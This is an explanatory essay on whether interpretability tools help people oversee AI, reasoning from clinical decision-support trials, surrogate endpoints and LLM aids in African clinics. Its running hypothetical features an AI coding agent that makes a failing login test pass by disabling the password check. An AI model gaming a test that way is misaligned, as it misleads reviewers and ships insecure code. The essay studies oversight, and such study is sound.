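# Do interpretability tools improve human oversight of AI? Lessons from clinical decision-support trials

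## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Some of its methods are becoming tools for people who supervise AI systems, on the testable assumption that seeing more of a model's workings will help them make better decisions about it.

A programmer at a software company asks an AI agent to fix a failing login test, and the agent returns a change to five files. A reviewer must approve or block the change, using the code, the agent's short description of it, and test results that all show a pass. In a second version of the job, the reviewer also sees a panel listing the internal features that were active while the model wrote each part of the code. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that researchers have labeled, for example as "authentication"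 or "skipping a check". If "skipping a check" appears next to a harmless-looking line, the reviewer may look again and find that the agent made the test pass by switching off the password check. The label may also be wrong, in which case the reviewer wastes twenty minutes on a sound change or blocks it. The question is whether, over many changes, reviewers make better decisions with the panel than without it.

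### Overseers and their tools

The reviewer is an overseer, a person who must accept, reject, correct or escalate what an AI system does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when its behaviour calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, even a perfect understanding of the agent doesn't make oversight more effective if the reviewer still lets the same faults through. They also argue that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. A panel of features can help a reviewer recognise a problem, but it doesn't give them the control to act.

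An explanation tool is anything that shows a person why a model gave an output, including a written rationale. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) lists the kinds most common in decision support ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). Feature attributions mark the inputs that most influenced the output. Counterfactuals describe a small change to the input that would have flipped the output, and example-based explanations show similar cases.

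An interpretability tool is an explanation tool that analyzes the model's internal computation. The reviewer's panel would probably use a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks the model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People or another model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it, and this labeling is one source of errors.

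Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice or warnings while they make decisions. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes a range from pop-up alerts about serious drug allergies to tools that use clinical prediction rules.

Overseers can err by accepting AI output that is wrong (overreliance) or rejecting output that is right (underreliance). Much overreliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The reviewer's panel could cause the reviewer to miss a problem in this way if the reviewer sees a list of innocent labels and decides to skim.

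Under the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly with the help of available "interpretation tools", and override or stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They are due to start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

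### From the tool to the outcome

Between the panel and a prevented harm lies a chain of steps, and a study can stop at any of them.

| Link | In the code-review case | What a study might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | The panel lists features that really did shape the change | The tool's accuracy, with no person present |
| Understanding | The reviewer grasps what the agent was doing | Whether people can predict the model's behaviour |
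| Decision | The reviewer blocks faulty changes and passes sound ones | Correct decisions, faults caught, time spent |
| Outcome | Less faulty code reaches users | Outages, security breaches, money lost |

Most evidence about a new tool sits near the top of the table. Radiologists have a similar scale with six levels. The lowest two concern the software alone, the third concerns whether radiologists diagnose better with it, and the upper three concern treatment, patients' health and costs to society. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, used papers published up to March 2023 to place 173 AI products certified for the European market on that scale. They found no peer-reviewed evidence for 34% of the products, and for another 35% the evidence stopped at the lowest two levels. About seven products in ten therefore had no peer-reviewed test of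 what happens when a doctor uses the software.

Interpretability tools may fail to improve oversight because people may not read what the tools display. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked online participants to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI suggestion, in most groups with an explanation, and then chose again. In one round the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside an explanation, and 87% of the participants shown it did not follow it. The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well, and it came in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Participants were taking the task seriously, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the suggestion to 72.3% after it, but they seem to have achieved this largely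 by glancing at what they were shown.

Understanding is separate from deciding, and researchers measure it differently, often through forward simulation, in which people try to predict the AI's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses forward simulation and distinguishes it from experiments in which people see the AI's output and then make their own decision. The paper also cautions anyone whose goal is understanding that an incorrect explanation can give people a coherent understanding of the wrong feature.

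A process measure records what the decision-maker did, such as ordering the recommended test, while an outcome endpoint records the result that matters, such as death or harm prevented. Kwan and colleagues concentrated on process measures because the immediate job of decision support is to change what clinicians do. How much patients benefit depends on how closely the process is linked to the outcome. This is the usual difficulty with surrogate endpoints, which are measures used in place of the outcome because they are quicker or cheaper to observe.

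Decision theory gives a reason to look hard at the human links. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They start from an ideal decision-maker who knows how cases and true answers go together. Let R_X be that person's expected score when using everything in the case, X, and let R_∅ be the score from the best single choice, repeated in every case. The difference,

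Δ = R_X − R_∅,

is the most that anyone could gain by telling cases apart. In their medical example a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping the biopsy scores 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate Δ at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score, so there is room for a tool to help. If Δ were close to zero, no explanation could do much, however good it was.

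They also prove that the ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation. The explanation is a function of the case and the model's prediction, so it cannot add information to those two. Any benefit to real people must come from helping them use the information they already have. The argument extends to features inside a model, which follow from the model's inputs and outputs, though no reviewer could work them out by reading the code. It assumes that the overseer has all the inputs that the model had, so a reviewer who has not seen the agent's full instructions might learn something new from the panel.

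### Four conditions

Experiments on AI assistance draw on four conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI's output, and the person with the output and an explanation. In the code-review case, these would be a programmer who writes the fix unaided, an agent whose changes go live with no review, a reviewer without the panel, and a reviewer with it. Researchers often call the third condition the AI-only arm, which is confusing because the condition includes a person and lacks only the explanation.

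Only a comparison between the last two conditions isolates the effect of the explanation. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and people alone are right 65% of the time. People who get the AI's answer and an explanation may well score 80%, but they could have done that by copying the answer every time. Haag pooled experiments using both comparisons and cautions that a comparison with unaided people cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. People given AI advice with explanations had an advantage of 0.52 over unaided people, on a scale explained below, and 0.09 over people given the advice without the explanation.

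*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions with three of the four conditions. Average accuracy was 60.2% for people alone, 59.4% for people with AI, and 59.8% for people with AI and an explanation of the system's fairness. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the last two figures, 0.4 percentage points. The differences among the three groups could easily be due to chance.

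Comparison with the AI-alone condition tests whether the person adds anything. Under the most demanding standard of oversight described by Gaube and colleagues, the human and the AI together should outperform either one alone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compares participants' accuracy with the AI's own. Similar proportions of participants beat the AI whether they saw its prediction alone or with a neutral explanation. The proportion was lower with explanations written to persuade, but the difference was not statistically significant.

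### Reading the numbers

The simplest way to express an effect is in percentage points. In the trials that Kwan and colleagues collected, a median of 39.4% of patients in the control groups received the recommended care, and decision support raised the figure by 5.8 points on average, to about 45%. That is a relative increase of about 15%, which someone writing a press release may well choose to report because it is the larger number.

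Raw points can't be compared between a study that counts correct diagnoses and one that scores essays out of 50. The standardized mean difference (SMD) puts both results on a common scale. It is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the mean. In the parole experiment, the explanation raised the mean score by 0.43 points before rounding, and scores in those two groups had a standard deviation of about 10.7, so the SMD is 0.43 / 10.7, or 0.04. By convention, an SMD of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. On a test with the same spread, Haag's 0.52 would be a difference of between five and six points, and the 0.09 would be about one point.

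Every such figure is an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain it is. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. The interval for the 5.8 points runs from 4.0 to 7.6. Because it lies entirely above zero, the effect is statistically significant at the usual threshold. If a small trial of the reviewer's panel showed a gain of 3 points with an interval from −5 to 11, that would be a null result, meaning one with no statistically significant difference. The panel could still be quite useful, or it could do harm.

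Heterogeneity is the extent to which the studies in a pooled analysis disagree. The statistic I² gives the percentage of variation among their results that is not due to sampling chance. Kwan and colleagues found an I² of 76%, so about three quarters of the variation reflected real differences among the trials. A quarter of the trials reported gains of between 10 and 62 points, so the average gain of 5.8 points is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect. In Haag's analysis, I² was 86% for the comparison with unaided people and 50% for the comparison that isolates the effect of the explanation.

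Measuring detection requires two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the overseer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the overseer wrongly flags. Suppose 20 of 100 code changes are faulty. Without the panel, a reviewer blocks 15 of the faulty changes and 8 of the 80 sound ones, for a sensitivity of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. With the panel, the reviewer blocks 18 faulty changes and 24 sound ones, for a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. Reporting only sensitivity would make the panel look like a success, even though correct decisions fell from 87 to 74. A reviewer who became more suspicious without learning anything from the panel could have produced the same pattern.

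The choice of measure can determine what a study appears to find. When participants in the parole experiment saw the fairness explanation, their overall accuracy hardly changed, but a significantly larger share of their decisions to deny parole were correct. The explanation used that same share as its metric, so the gain appeared where the explanation had directed their attention.

### Why medicine is a useful comparison

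A doctor looking at an alert is in much the same position as the code reviewer. Both have expertise of their own and receive advice that is often right but sometimes wrong, and mistakenly trusting or dismissing it can have serious consequences. Doctors also work with such software every day and experience alert fatigue, a decline in attention when many warnings are irrelevant or false. The comparison is imperfect because a reminder to follow an accepted guideline is easier to judge than an agent's new code.

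Medicine also has a long record of randomized trials, in which researchers assign the tool by chance so that the groups do not differ systematically in anything else. Haynes and Wilczynski (2010), in *Effects of computerized clinical decision support systems on practitioner performance*, argued that decision support should be rigorously evaluated before wide use, like any other healthcare intervention. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (2013) drew on 162 randomized trials. Kwan and colleagues' analysis covers 122 trials, most of them randomized, with 10,790 clinicians and other providers and about 1.2 million patients.

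These trials took place in ordinary care, inside the record systems that clinicians already used, and Kwan and colleagues excluded studies with simulated patients. Most of the trials assigned the software to whole practices or individual clinicians instead of individual patients, which is sensible because a doctor who learns from an alert about one patient may treat the next one differently. The control groups gave usual care without the software. Of the four conditions, the trials compare the person alone with the person who has advice. They can show how much good advice changes expert decisions, which provides a baseline for anything an explanation might add.

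## How much clinical decision support changes what clinicians do

Much of the software in these trials does something simple. Roshanov and colleagues describe an example from New Zealand in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*. When a family doctor opened the record of a patient at risk of diabetes, an icon flashed slowly on the screen. Clicking it brought up a brief suggestion to test the patient's blood glucose, and the icon kept flashing until someone marked the screening as complete.

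A trial of such a system compares how many eligible patients get the test with and without the icon. Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 such comparisons from 108 studies and found an average gain of 5.8 percentage points.

The gain varied only modestly by task, from 4.4 points for prescribing to 5.9 for vaccination, 6.8 for ordering tests and 7.1 for documentation. Kwan and colleagues also made a deliberately generous calculation using only the best result from each trial. This raised the average gain to 8.5 points, which would still leave more than half of patients without the recommended care. Thirty trials also reported clinical endpoints, such as reaching a blood pressure target. The median gain in these endpoints was 0.3 points, which is smaller because care is only one of many influences on health.

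### How often clinicians use the support

*Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) measured uptake of systems that clinicians were free to ignore. Uptake is the number of times clinicians used a system divided by the number of times they could have used it. Across 55 studies, it averaged 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2 to 47.1). About 66% of clinicians used the system at least once, but uptake was 26% when researchers counted single events, such as alerts.

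Researchers reported uptake in only 55 of the 443 studies that otherwise qualified, and that share barely changed after a 2011 guideline recommended reporting it. Kouri and colleagues suspect that true uptake is lower than the published figures, because researchers are more likely to publish favourable ones.

The average gain of 5.8 points covers all eligible patients, including those whose doctor never looked at the advice. If software helps only when clinicians use it, and they use it 34% of the time, the gain is about 17 points in the cases where they do. This estimate is rough because it combines two different sets of trials. Clinicians may also use a tool mainly when they are unsure, and a doctor who reads one reminder may remember it with the next patient. Only a record of use can distinguish software that nobody opens from software that people read without benefit, because both can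 produce the same disappointing average.

Kouri and colleagues looked for predictors of uptake among 52 features. Uptake was higher when developers had formally checked the patient data the system would use, and when they had dealt with other obstacles to the recommended action, such as the cost of a drug. The features also included whether the system presented its reasoning or cited evidence, and whether it made clear why it had appeared, but neither was in the final model. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, but it gives little support to the idea that clinicians ignore advice because it lacks an explanation.

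### Features that go with larger effects

Kwan and colleagues used meta-regression to find out how the quarter of trials with the largest gains differed from the rest. This method treats each trial as a data point and compares the results of trials with and without a given feature. They tested 28 features one at a time.

Gains were 4.8 points larger (0.1 to 9.6) when clinicians had to acknowledge the advice and record a reason for declining it. They were 4.4 points larger (0.9 to 7.9) when clinicians could carry out the recommended action inside the tool, without searching for the right order form. Trials with fewer patients than the median reported gains 3.7 points larger than the rest. Gains were also about three points larger in trials where few patients were already getting the recommended care.

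Low starting rates leave more room for improvement. In a trial described in *Beyond Imaging Overuse*, 77.0% of CT and MRI orders were already appropriate, and software for ordering scans raised the figure to 80.1%. It is harder to explain why small trials show larger effects. Small trials that find little effect may go unpublished, which would make the published ones overstate the benefit. *Clinical decision support systems for maternity care* suggests instead that a tool tested in a few centres may suit local conditions better.

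Roshanov and colleagues instead classed a trial as effective if the software significantly improved the main measures of care or of patients' health, and 94 of 162 trials (58%) met that standard. They reported their results as odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio is the odds with a feature divided by the odds without it.

The odds of success were 11.23 times as high when systems required clinicians to give a reason for overriding advice, but the confidence interval (1.98 to 63.72) leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. The odds were also higher when the system advised patients as well as clinicians (odds ratio 2.77) and when its developers ran the trial (4.35). They were lower when the advice appeared inside electronic charting or ordering systems (0.37), perhaps because clinicians saw many other alerts there.

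Making advice hard to refuse can also do harm. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert that warned doctors against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic. To override it, doctors had to certify that the patient had a particular kind of pneumonia or contact the pharmacist. They dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% in a control group where pharmacists phoned doctors about the interaction. The investigators stopped the trial early because the alert had inappropriately delayed treatment for four patients.

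Trials that compare the same kind of support with and without a feature give better evidence about that feature. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) found 66 such trials, and their results differ from those of the meta-regressions on some important points.

| Feature | Kwan and colleagues: difference between trials, in points | Roshanov and colleagues: odds ratio for success | Van de Velde and colleagues: head-to-head trials, in points |
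|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician must respond or give a reason | +4.8 | 11.23 | +0.1 |
| Advice appears automatically | +2.4, not significant | No significant association | +22.2 |
| Advice goes to patients | Not tested | 2.77 | +5.1 |
| Developers tested their own system | −1.5, not significant | 4.35 | Not tested |

Each head-to-head figure comes from one to three trials, and Van de Velde and colleagues rate the certainty of these figures as low. The 0.1 in the top row comes from a single trial, which had a broader requirement to respond to the advice. This result weakens what had looked like the most promising finding in both meta-regressions, but it doesn't show that asking for reasons is useless.

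Meta-regression can mislead because the features it compares are not randomly assigned across trials, even when clinicians are randomly assigned to the software within each trial. For example, a hospital might require a reason only when doctors dismiss its most serious warnings, which they would have followed anyway. An analyst comparing trials would then mistake the effect of the warnings' seriousness for an effect of requiring a reason.

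### Why most of the variation remains unexplained

Kwan and colleagues combined the promising characteristics in one model and removed, step by step, those that added little. The requirement to give a reason and the ability to act inside the tool dropped out. Two significant predictors remained. Gains were 13.6 points larger in children's medicine and 3.2 points larger where baseline adherence was low. However, the model left the heterogeneity essentially unchanged.

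A predictor can be statistically significant and still explain very little of the variation between trials, because trials that share a feature may differ enormously. Only nine of the 122 trials were in children's medicine, so that setting cannot explain the differences among the other 113. When the trials are split in half by baseline adherence, the average effects of the two halves differ by 3.2 points, which puts each half only 1.6 points from the middle. By comparison, a quarter of all trials are more than four points above the average.

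Some of the single-feature results may also be due to chance. If none of the 28 characteristics mattered, one or two would probably still be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Roshanov and colleagues guarded against this by limiting their main analysis to six factors chosen in advance, about one for every ten ineffective trials. They calculate that an earlier review, which tested 15 factors on 71 comparisons, would have needed 460 comparisons to meet that standard. Even their own model misclassified about a fifth of the effective systems and a third of the ineffective ones.

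The missing explanation probably lies in factors that trial reports seldom record. Kwan and colleagues mention training, the number of alerts per visit and burnout, and Roshanov and colleagues could not assess leadership or how easy the software was to use. The effect may also depend on whether the software addresses the real obstacle. Kwan and colleagues describe a pop-up that lists the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic, shown to a doctor whose patient is getting worse. The pop-up does nothing about the doctor's fear of losing the patient. By contrast, the maternity review describes a hospital vaccination policy that had reached no eligible mothers until a simple change to the workflow raised coverage to 59%.

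### Reviews from 2024 to 2026

Later reviews have not changed the general picture. *Digital patient safety interventions in primary care* (Tsang, Planner and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent review, covers 74 randomized trials, four fifths of which included decision support. It found an odds ratio of 1.46 for safer handling of medication, close to the 1.43 that Kwan and colleagues found when they pooled their own trials on that scale. Odds ratios tend to look more impressive than percentage points. An odds ratio of 1.46 would raise a rate of 40% to about 49%, a gain of about 9 percentage points.

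The estimate fell to 1.27 in trials with a low risk of bias, and was 1.21 for decision support used alone. It was 1.75 for systems that also gave clinicians regular reports on their past performance. Tsang and colleagues also found signs that small trials with weak results were missing from the literature. Heterogeneity was even greater than in Kwan's analysis, with an I² of 98.6% for medication safety.

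Reviews of narrower fields report odds ratios in a similar range. The maternity review gives 1.69 for achieving a desired outcome. *Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing* reports 1.75 for following the guideline and 1.26 for choosing an antibiotic that covered the bacterium responsible. The confidence interval for the second result, 0.97 to 1.63, includes 1, so although doctors followed the guideline more often, it is unclear whether they chose the right drug more often.

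Most of this software applies fixed rules, and systems that learn from data might do better. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found ten studies of learned systems in routine use, with mixed results. An AI system that read heart tracings raised the share of patients newly diagnosed with a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1%. A system that searched medical records for signs of dementia did not increase diagnoses on its own (10.3%, against 12.4% with usual care), but diagnoses rose to 15.4% when researchers paired it with a questionnaire for patients. These results fit what Kwan and colleagues argued in 2020, that even a very good algorithm still works by alerting a clinician, so the usual small to moderate effect of alerts limits what it can achieve.

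### When analysts count patients as if they were independent

Of the 129 trials that met Kwan and colleagues' criteria, including seven without usable data, 113 (88%) assigned the software to providers or groups of providers. In *Clinical Decision Support and Cardiometabolic Medication Adherence*, by contrast, each clinician treated patients in both groups after the pandemic disrupted the original plan to assign whole clinics. Any benefit that spread to the comparison patients would make the software look less useful than it was.

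When a trial assigns providers rather than individual patients to study groups, its patients are not independent data points. Patients of the same doctor tend to get similar care, so each additional one adds less information than a patient of a new doctor would. Analyzing all patients as independent is a unit-of-analysis error, which Kwan and colleagues found in 18 of the 113 trials (16%).

Suppose a trial has 20 doctors, ten with the software and ten without, and each treats 100 patients. The doctors have different habits, so their rates of recommended care spread around 40% with a standard deviation of 15 points. The software group's rate is 6 points higher. An analyst who treats the 2,000 patients as independent gets a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10 points and concludes that the software worked. Using the 20 doctors as the units instead gives an interval of about −9 to 21, because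 a gap of this size could easily result from which doctors were in which group. With these numbers, wrongly treating patients as independent would give a "significant" result in more than half of all trials of software that did nothing.

The error does not undermine the 5.8-point estimate, because Kwan and colleagues went back to the patient counts and widened each trial's margin of error to allow for the similarity among one provider's patients. Tsang and colleagues could not always do this and used some published figures unadjusted, so some of their intervals may be too narrow. A tally of significant results, such as the 58% in Roshanov's review, is more vulnerable unless the reviewers reanalyze each trial, since a falsely narrow interval can make a nonsignificant result look significant. Anyone testing the code-review panel could make the same error. If 20 reviewers each judge 100 changes,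 their 2,000 decisions are not independent, so the trial needs more reviewers than that total suggests.

### What to expect from an explanation tool

An explanation will probably have a smaller effect than the advice itself, because it is added to advice the person already has. Printed reminders offer a rough parallel. Arditi, Rège-Walther and colleagues (2017), in *Computer-generated reminders delivered on paper to healthcare professionals*, found a median gain of 11.0 points when clinicians got reminders alone and 4.0 when they got them on top of another measure, such as training. Explanation tools are more like the second case, though the two figures come from different sets of comparisons.

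A few results concern explanations more directly, and they conflict. In Kwan and colleagues' analysis, gains were 1.1 points smaller in trials whose software showed supporting information on the screen than in the others (interval −4.7 to 2.5). For printed reminders, Cochrane's *Computer-generated reminders on paper benefit quality of care* links explaining the advice to better results. Van de Velde and colleagues estimated a 5.0-point benefit from citing more evidence, but in one trial, showing the specific patient data behind the advice reduced adherence by 4.0 points.

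Before any trial of an explanation tool, a reasonable expectation is that it will raise the share of correct decisions by zero to three percentage points on average, though a small loss would not be surprising. This range is a judgment rather than a calculation. Gains of ten points or more are possible, especially where overseers now miss most faults and the tool addresses the reason they miss them. But nobody has found a feature that reliably predicts such gains for decision support, so a developer's confidence that a new tool will achieve them should carry little weight.

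The medical figures may overstate how much similar tools would improve AI oversight, because most of these trials count following the advice as success. That is reasonable when the advice is to vaccinate a child on schedule. But an overseer has to accept good output and reject bad output, and a tool that makes people more compliant helps only with the first. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 articles, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in AI and could also increase their trust in wrong recommendations. If the code-review panel had that effect, reviewers would approve more sound changes, but more of them would also approve the change that switched off the password check.

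## Whether better decisions led to better outcomes for patients

Most trials of decision support rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as whether the doctor ordered the recommended test, because deaths and strokes are rare or slow to appear. The surrogate can poorly predict how much patients benefit. In Kwan and colleagues' analysis, clinical endpoints improved far less than recommended care did.

### When a surrogate can stand in for an outcome

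It is tempting to accept any measure that correlates strongly with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a stricter standard: a test of whether treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. This requires that once the surrogate is known, the treatment tells nothing more about the outcome. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome,

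P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where the vertical bar means "given". (Prentice wrote the condition in terms of the rate at which patients die or fall ill at each moment.) The surrogate must also help to predict the outcome, since otherwise a change in it would mean nothing. Together, these conditions imply that any effect of the treatment on the outcome passes through the surrogate.

Suppose a company judges its code-review panel by the share of faulty changes that reviewers block. Of 100 faulty changes, 20 would cause an outage and 80 are trivial. Without the panel, reviewers block 60 faulty changes, 15 of them serious and 45 trivial. With the panel, they block 72, of which 12 are serious and 60 trivial. The share blocked, which is the surrogate measure, improves by 12 points, but outages rise from five to eight.

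The criterion fails here because a missed fault is more likely to cause an outage when the reviewer has the panel. With the panel, 8 of the 28 missed faults (29%) cause an outage, compared with 5 of 40 (12.5%) without it. If the company also recorded how serious each fault was, the criterion would hold, because a missed serious fault causes an outage whether or not the reviewer had the panel. Prentice suggests a similar change for cancer trials, where adding a category for tumours that shrink only partly may make tumour response a better surrogate for survival.

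Such repairs can be hard to get right. Prentice discusses using "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death in screening trials. The definition must be broad enough that women without advanced cancer have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women with advanced cancer die at the same rate whether or not they went to screening. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

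A surrogate that works for one treatment may not work for another. Blood pressure may be a reasonable surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a measure that predicted fewer outages with one explanation tool might not do so with a tool that highlights different faults.

Few surrogates are likely to satisfy the criterion exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and a guideline for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, considers it conceptually important but of limited practical use. Checking it also requires data on the true outcome, which researchers use surrogates to avoid collecting. The criterion is still a useful reminder to ask how any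 tool could affect the outcome other than through what is being measured.

The classic example of a surrogate that failed comes from cardiology. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs flecainide and encainide suppress those beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first found a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo, so everyone who was randomized had already responded to treatment as measured by the usual surrogate.

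The investigators stopped the test of both drugs in 1989 because too many patients taking them were dying. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%) died over an average of ten months (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Two thirds of the deaths were from arrhythmia, the kind of death the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had caused them.

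### Better notes in Kenya and Nigeria

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer rather than a physician. Clinical officers have three years of training and an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to the language model GPT-4o at each stage of a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

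*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who rated the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about 5.5 and 7.2 fewer per 100 visits. When clinic staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

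The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down. AI Consult alerts clinicians to missing details, so it could have improved the records more than the care. Several of the researchers also worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model AI Consult uses.

A randomized trial that measured a patient outcome followed in 2026. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Neither the people who phoned patients nor the physicians who judged each event knew which group a patient was in.

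The records again improved with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a more favourable rating from expert reviewers were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% without it (94 of 4,654).

These raw percentages are slightly worse for the tool group, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08) suggests a benefit. The adjustment allows for differences among clinics and officers. One clinic treated 23% of the patients in the tool group but 9% of the controls. If treatment fails more often at that clinic for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

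The results do not rule out a useful benefit. The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 13 fewer to one more. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, and the model costs about four cents per patient. If the estimate of five is right, the tool would prevent roughly 1,800 failures a year for about $8 each, not counting staff and software. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, an ambitious target for advice that clinicians were free to ignore. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths.

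Some of the benefit may have been lost because clinical officers often did not fully follow the tool's advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The reviewers thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was justified in 28.4%. Some specific kinds of care also did not clearly improve. For example, officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with the tool and 5.5% without it.

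The plans may also have looked better on paper than they were. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, investigated this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, by having the same plans assessed in several ways. Community health workers examined 660 patients and drafted a plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions without being told which was which. Academic physicians reviewed the written notes for 59 patients, and laboratory tests checked for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

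| Who or what judged the plans | Basis | Effect of the model's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers | Their own use of the feedback | They said it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic reviewers | Notes on 59 patients | Plans with any error fell by 15.8 points |
| On-site physicians | The same 59 patients, whom they had examined | Plans with any error fell by 3.6 points, not significant |
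| On-site physicians | 450 patients, whom they had examined | Plans with any error fell by 0.9 points, not significant |
| Laboratory tests | Three common conditions | Wrong treatment fell by 0.4 points, not significant |

The on-site physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The health workers revised what they prescribed for 54% of patients. After the feedback, they added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, but only one of each came back positive. They avoided 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, but also dropped one that would have been positive.

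The academic reviewers may have been right. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whom the reviewers expected to benefit more from extra treatment than the on-site physicians did. The reviewers had more training, but the on-site physicians had met the patients. Abaluck and colleagues also chose the 59 patients partly because their plans had seemed especially harmful, so the size of the disagreement may not be typical. Even so, a study that relied on the note reviewers would have reported a clear success, while one that relied on the physicians or laboratory tests would not have.

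The health workers were only slightly better than chance at filtering the model's advice. About 53% of all its recommendations would have brought a plan closer to the physician's own, compared with 58% of those the workers adopted. The workers reported model errors in only 0.5% of visits, perhaps because each report required a written explanation. The study could not measure any effect on patients' health, because physicians treated every patient and the workers' plans did not affect care.

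### A kidney alert that changed care

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects about 15% of hospital patients, and doctors often miss it because it causes no symptoms. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested a pop-up that appeared when a patient's blood tests met the definition of the condition. It offered a link to standard orders but no advice about the particular patient. Similarly, the code-review panel can point to a possible problem but leaves the reviewer to work out what to do.

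The researchers randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six American hospitals to care with or without alerts. Clinicians recorded the condition for 70.0% of patients with alerts and 63.0% of those without. They ordered urine tests for 17.0% instead of 14.9%, and continuous intravenous fluids for 38.4% instead of 34.8%. But 21.3% of patients with alerts got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of those without.

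The relative risk, which is the risk with alerts divided by the risk without them, was 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13). The researchers had decided in advance that a 20% reduction would justify interrupting clinicians, and the interval excludes a reduction larger than about 7%. One likely reason the alerts did not achieve this is that kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment. More fluid may help one patient and overload another, so ordering more of it does not necessarily improve care.

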